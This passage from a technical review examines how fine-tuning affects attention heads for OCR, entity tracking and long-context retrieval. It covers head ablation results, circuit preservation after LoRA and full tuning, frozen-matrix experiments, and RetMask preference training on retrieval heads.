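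On tables, removing 20 random heads from the untuned Qwen3-VL-2B does about as much damage as removing the 20 chosen ones. Removing five random heads does more damage than removing five from the set chosen before tuning (TEDS of 0.603 against 0.645), and the gap is wider with ten (0.579 against 0.673). After tuning, removing random heads has little effect, while removing the chosen 20 still lowers TEDS from 0.926 to 0.491.

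This change is real, but it is not a change in the ranking of the heads. Many disturbances seem to disrupt the untuned model's table writing, perhaps because it has to follow a long instruction about the HTML format. Tuning may have made the format routine, so that only the loss of the reading heads still causes failure. This explanation is tentative because the test included so few tables.

Tuning also made Qwen2-VL-2B less sensitive to losing a few of its leading heads when transcribing text, even though the scores became more concentrated in those heads. Removing the top five raised NED from 0.080 to 0.140 before tuning and had no effect afterwards. For tables, removing the top 20 lowered the score by 0.460 before tuning and by 0.667 afterwards. But the tuned model's intact score was also higher, so as a share of that score, the drop grew only from 75% to 79%.

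### Whether tuning reweights an existing circuit

Huangfu and colleagues conclude that tuning preserves and reweights an existing circuit. The evidence for preservation is good, at least for the leading heads, but the evidence that reweighting explains the improvement is much weaker.

The tuned and untuned models differed in their prompts as well as their weights. The untuned models received detailed instructions about the required format, while the tuned models received only short labels such as "Text Recognition:". Heads can attend to the prompt as well as the image, so a new prompt could change their scores even with the same weights. Any apparent strengthening or weakening of heads could therefore be due to the prompt. The finding that most leading heads stayed the same still holds, since a change of prompt would more likely reduce the overlap than increase it. Running each version with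 both prompts would separate the effects of prompt and training.

LoRA also makes existing heads more likely to be preserved, because a rank-32 correction trained on 12,000 examples has limited room to build new ones. A model might keep 18 of its top 20 OCR heads after any training this light, even training unrelated to documents. Tuning the same models on questions about photographs, for example, would show how much of the stability is specific to OCR. Training all the weights for longer would show whether the heads stay stable when training can change more of the model.

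Tuning could have improved the model in several ways that attention scores don't measure. It might change a head's value and output matrices, so that the head attends to the same patch but passes on a clearer signal. It might also improve the MLPs that use this signal, or the heads that help the model track its position on the page. Huangfu and colleagues tested what the heads pass on by swapping characters, as described earlier, but only in Qwen2-VL-2B before tuning. Repeating that test on the tuned version would show whether the same attention now delivers more information about the character.

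Huangfu and colleagues did not compare GLM-OCR, MinerU2.5 or PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, which are OCR models that people use, with the base model each started from. Their title refers to how vision-language models become OCR specialists, but their before-and-after evidence comes only from their own two small tuning runs, one of which did not improve the model at plain text.

### Fine-tuned circuits in text models

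*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tests the same idea more directly in text models. It studies entity tracking, the ability to remember which object belongs where. The model reads a description of what is in seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and later has to complete "Box F contains the".

With path patching, they found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B. The last heads in the circuit attend to the correct object and copy it to the output, much as retrieval heads do. The earlier heads work out the position of that object and pass it on. The researchers then replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages and tested the same 72 heads in three models tuned from Llama-7B:

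| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Not tuned | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random circuits of the same size had almost zero accuracy, so the original circuit still worked after tuning. Its accuracy even rose, from 0.66 to 0.72 or 0.73, but that accounts for less than half of the 0.16 gain in the two arithmetic models. The rest required heads outside the original circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits again in these two models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

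Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had the same training data, but only Goat-7B used LoRA, and the results are nearly the same. LoRA's limits therefore don't always explain why a circuit is preserved. The larger circuits also show that a top-20 comparison can miss changes, because a model can keep its leading heads and still gain many weaker ones. This may have happened to some extent in the OCR comparisons, where the number of heads above the thresholds rose in five of six cases.

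Prakash and colleagues also located the improvement by inserting the activity of a tuned model's circuit heads into the untuned Llama-7B, which made it more accurate. The gain came mainly from better information about the object's position, which helped the last heads attend to the right place. The same method could identify what OCR tuning improves, since the tuned and untuned Qwen models have the same structure.

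Some later work focuses more on new heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compares circuits before and after training for reasoning and looks for heads that appear only afterwards. To test these "emergent" heads, the researchers zeroed roughly 5 to 10 of them in the trained model and measured the effect on reasoning benchmarks. They conclude that this training reshapes the model by strengthening particular heads.

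That conflicts less with the work of Prakash and colleagues than it seems to. Training does not add heads to the network, so an emergent head is an old one that previously had too little effect to count. Whether researchers call it new or reweighted depends partly on how much effect they require before counting a head as part of a circuit. The important question is whether the head already did a weaker version of the same job before training. Switching it off after training cannot answer this, because that shows only how much the trained model depends on the head.

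### Better retrieval with fixed attention matrices

A model can also get better at retrieval without any change to its heads' weights. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained 0.6-billion-parameter text models from scratch, first on inputs of 4,096 tokens and then on inputs of 262,144. They gave some models many narrow heads and others fewer, wider ones. In one condition, they froze the query, key, value and output matrices during the second stage and trained only the rest of the model.

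The table shows the average number of retrieval heads over three runs, before and after full training on long inputs. The last two columns give the gain in points on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long texts.

| Length of a head's vectors | Retrieval heads before → after | Heads in both | Gain with frozen matrices | Further gain with full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.0 | −0.01 | 2.19 |
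| 256 | 8.3 → 8.3 | 8.0 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
| 512 | 5.0 → 6.3 | 5.0 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

Nearly every retrieval head was still a retrieval head after training, as Wu and colleagues found in larger models, and the models with the narrowest heads gained three. In the models with the widest heads, about three quarters of the improvement occurred even when the heads' matrices were frozen. That improvement came from changes to other components, which could still alter where the heads attended by changing the heads' input vectors.

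The same could be true of OCR tuning. A nearly unchanged list of leading heads is equally consistent with tuning that adjusts those heads and tuning that leaves them alone but improves their input. Freezing the attention matrices during OCR tuning would distinguish the two. If Qwen2-VL-2B still improved as much on text and tables, reweighting the heads could not be the main explanation.

### Training aimed at retrieval heads

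The changes so far have been side effects of training for something else, but Ma and Okazaki tried to strengthen retrieval heads on purpose. Their method, RetMask, has the model answer each request twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads switched off, and then trains it to prefer the normal answer. Nobody has to judge the answers, because they assume that the one produced without retrieval heads is worse.

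The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, β controls how strongly changes in probability count, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the bracket is log 4 = 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.626.

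The next table shows scores for 128,000-token inputs on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks. Ma and Okazaki also produced rejected answers by switching off other heads, to test whether the choice of heads mattered.

| Heads switched off for the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Random, from all heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Random, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
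| Retrieval heads | 48.68 | 45.62 |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.28 points, but switching off other heads also gave a gain of 0.79, so about 1.5 points depend on the retrieval heads. The largest relative gains were in writing answers with citations (from 3.09 to 5.25) and ranking passages (from 13.73 to 18.16). In Qwen3-8B at this length, random heads worked slightly better than retrieval heads. At 8,000 tokens, however, training with random heads lowered its score by 3.2 points, while training with retrieval heads raised it by 0.6.

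Ma and Okazaki attribute the weaker effect in Qwen3-8B to its more evenly spread retrieval scores. When retrieval is spread across many heads, switching off the highest-scoring ones does less damage, so the two answers differ less and the model has less to learn from. The results from their four models fit this explanation, but four are too few to establish it.

Training changed the heads much as the researchers intended. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average retrieval score of the 40 heads they had switched off rose by 0.051, while the average for the others rose by 0.001. Training can therefore strengthen a chosen group of existing heads and almost no others, as Huangfu and colleagues suppose happens in OCR tuning. The training requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495, yet performance improved on inputs hundreds of times longer. The experiment does not show that the higher scores caused the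 better performance, since both could result from other changes in the model.

Park and colleagues applied the same method to the heads that locate objects, using 6,000 pairs of answers. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.78 percentage points on three benchmarks, more than with random heads. Neither group tried the method on OCR heads. A test would pair a model's normal transcriptions with those it writes when its top OCR heads are turned off, then check whether training on the pairs improves reading more than the same training with layer-matched random heads.
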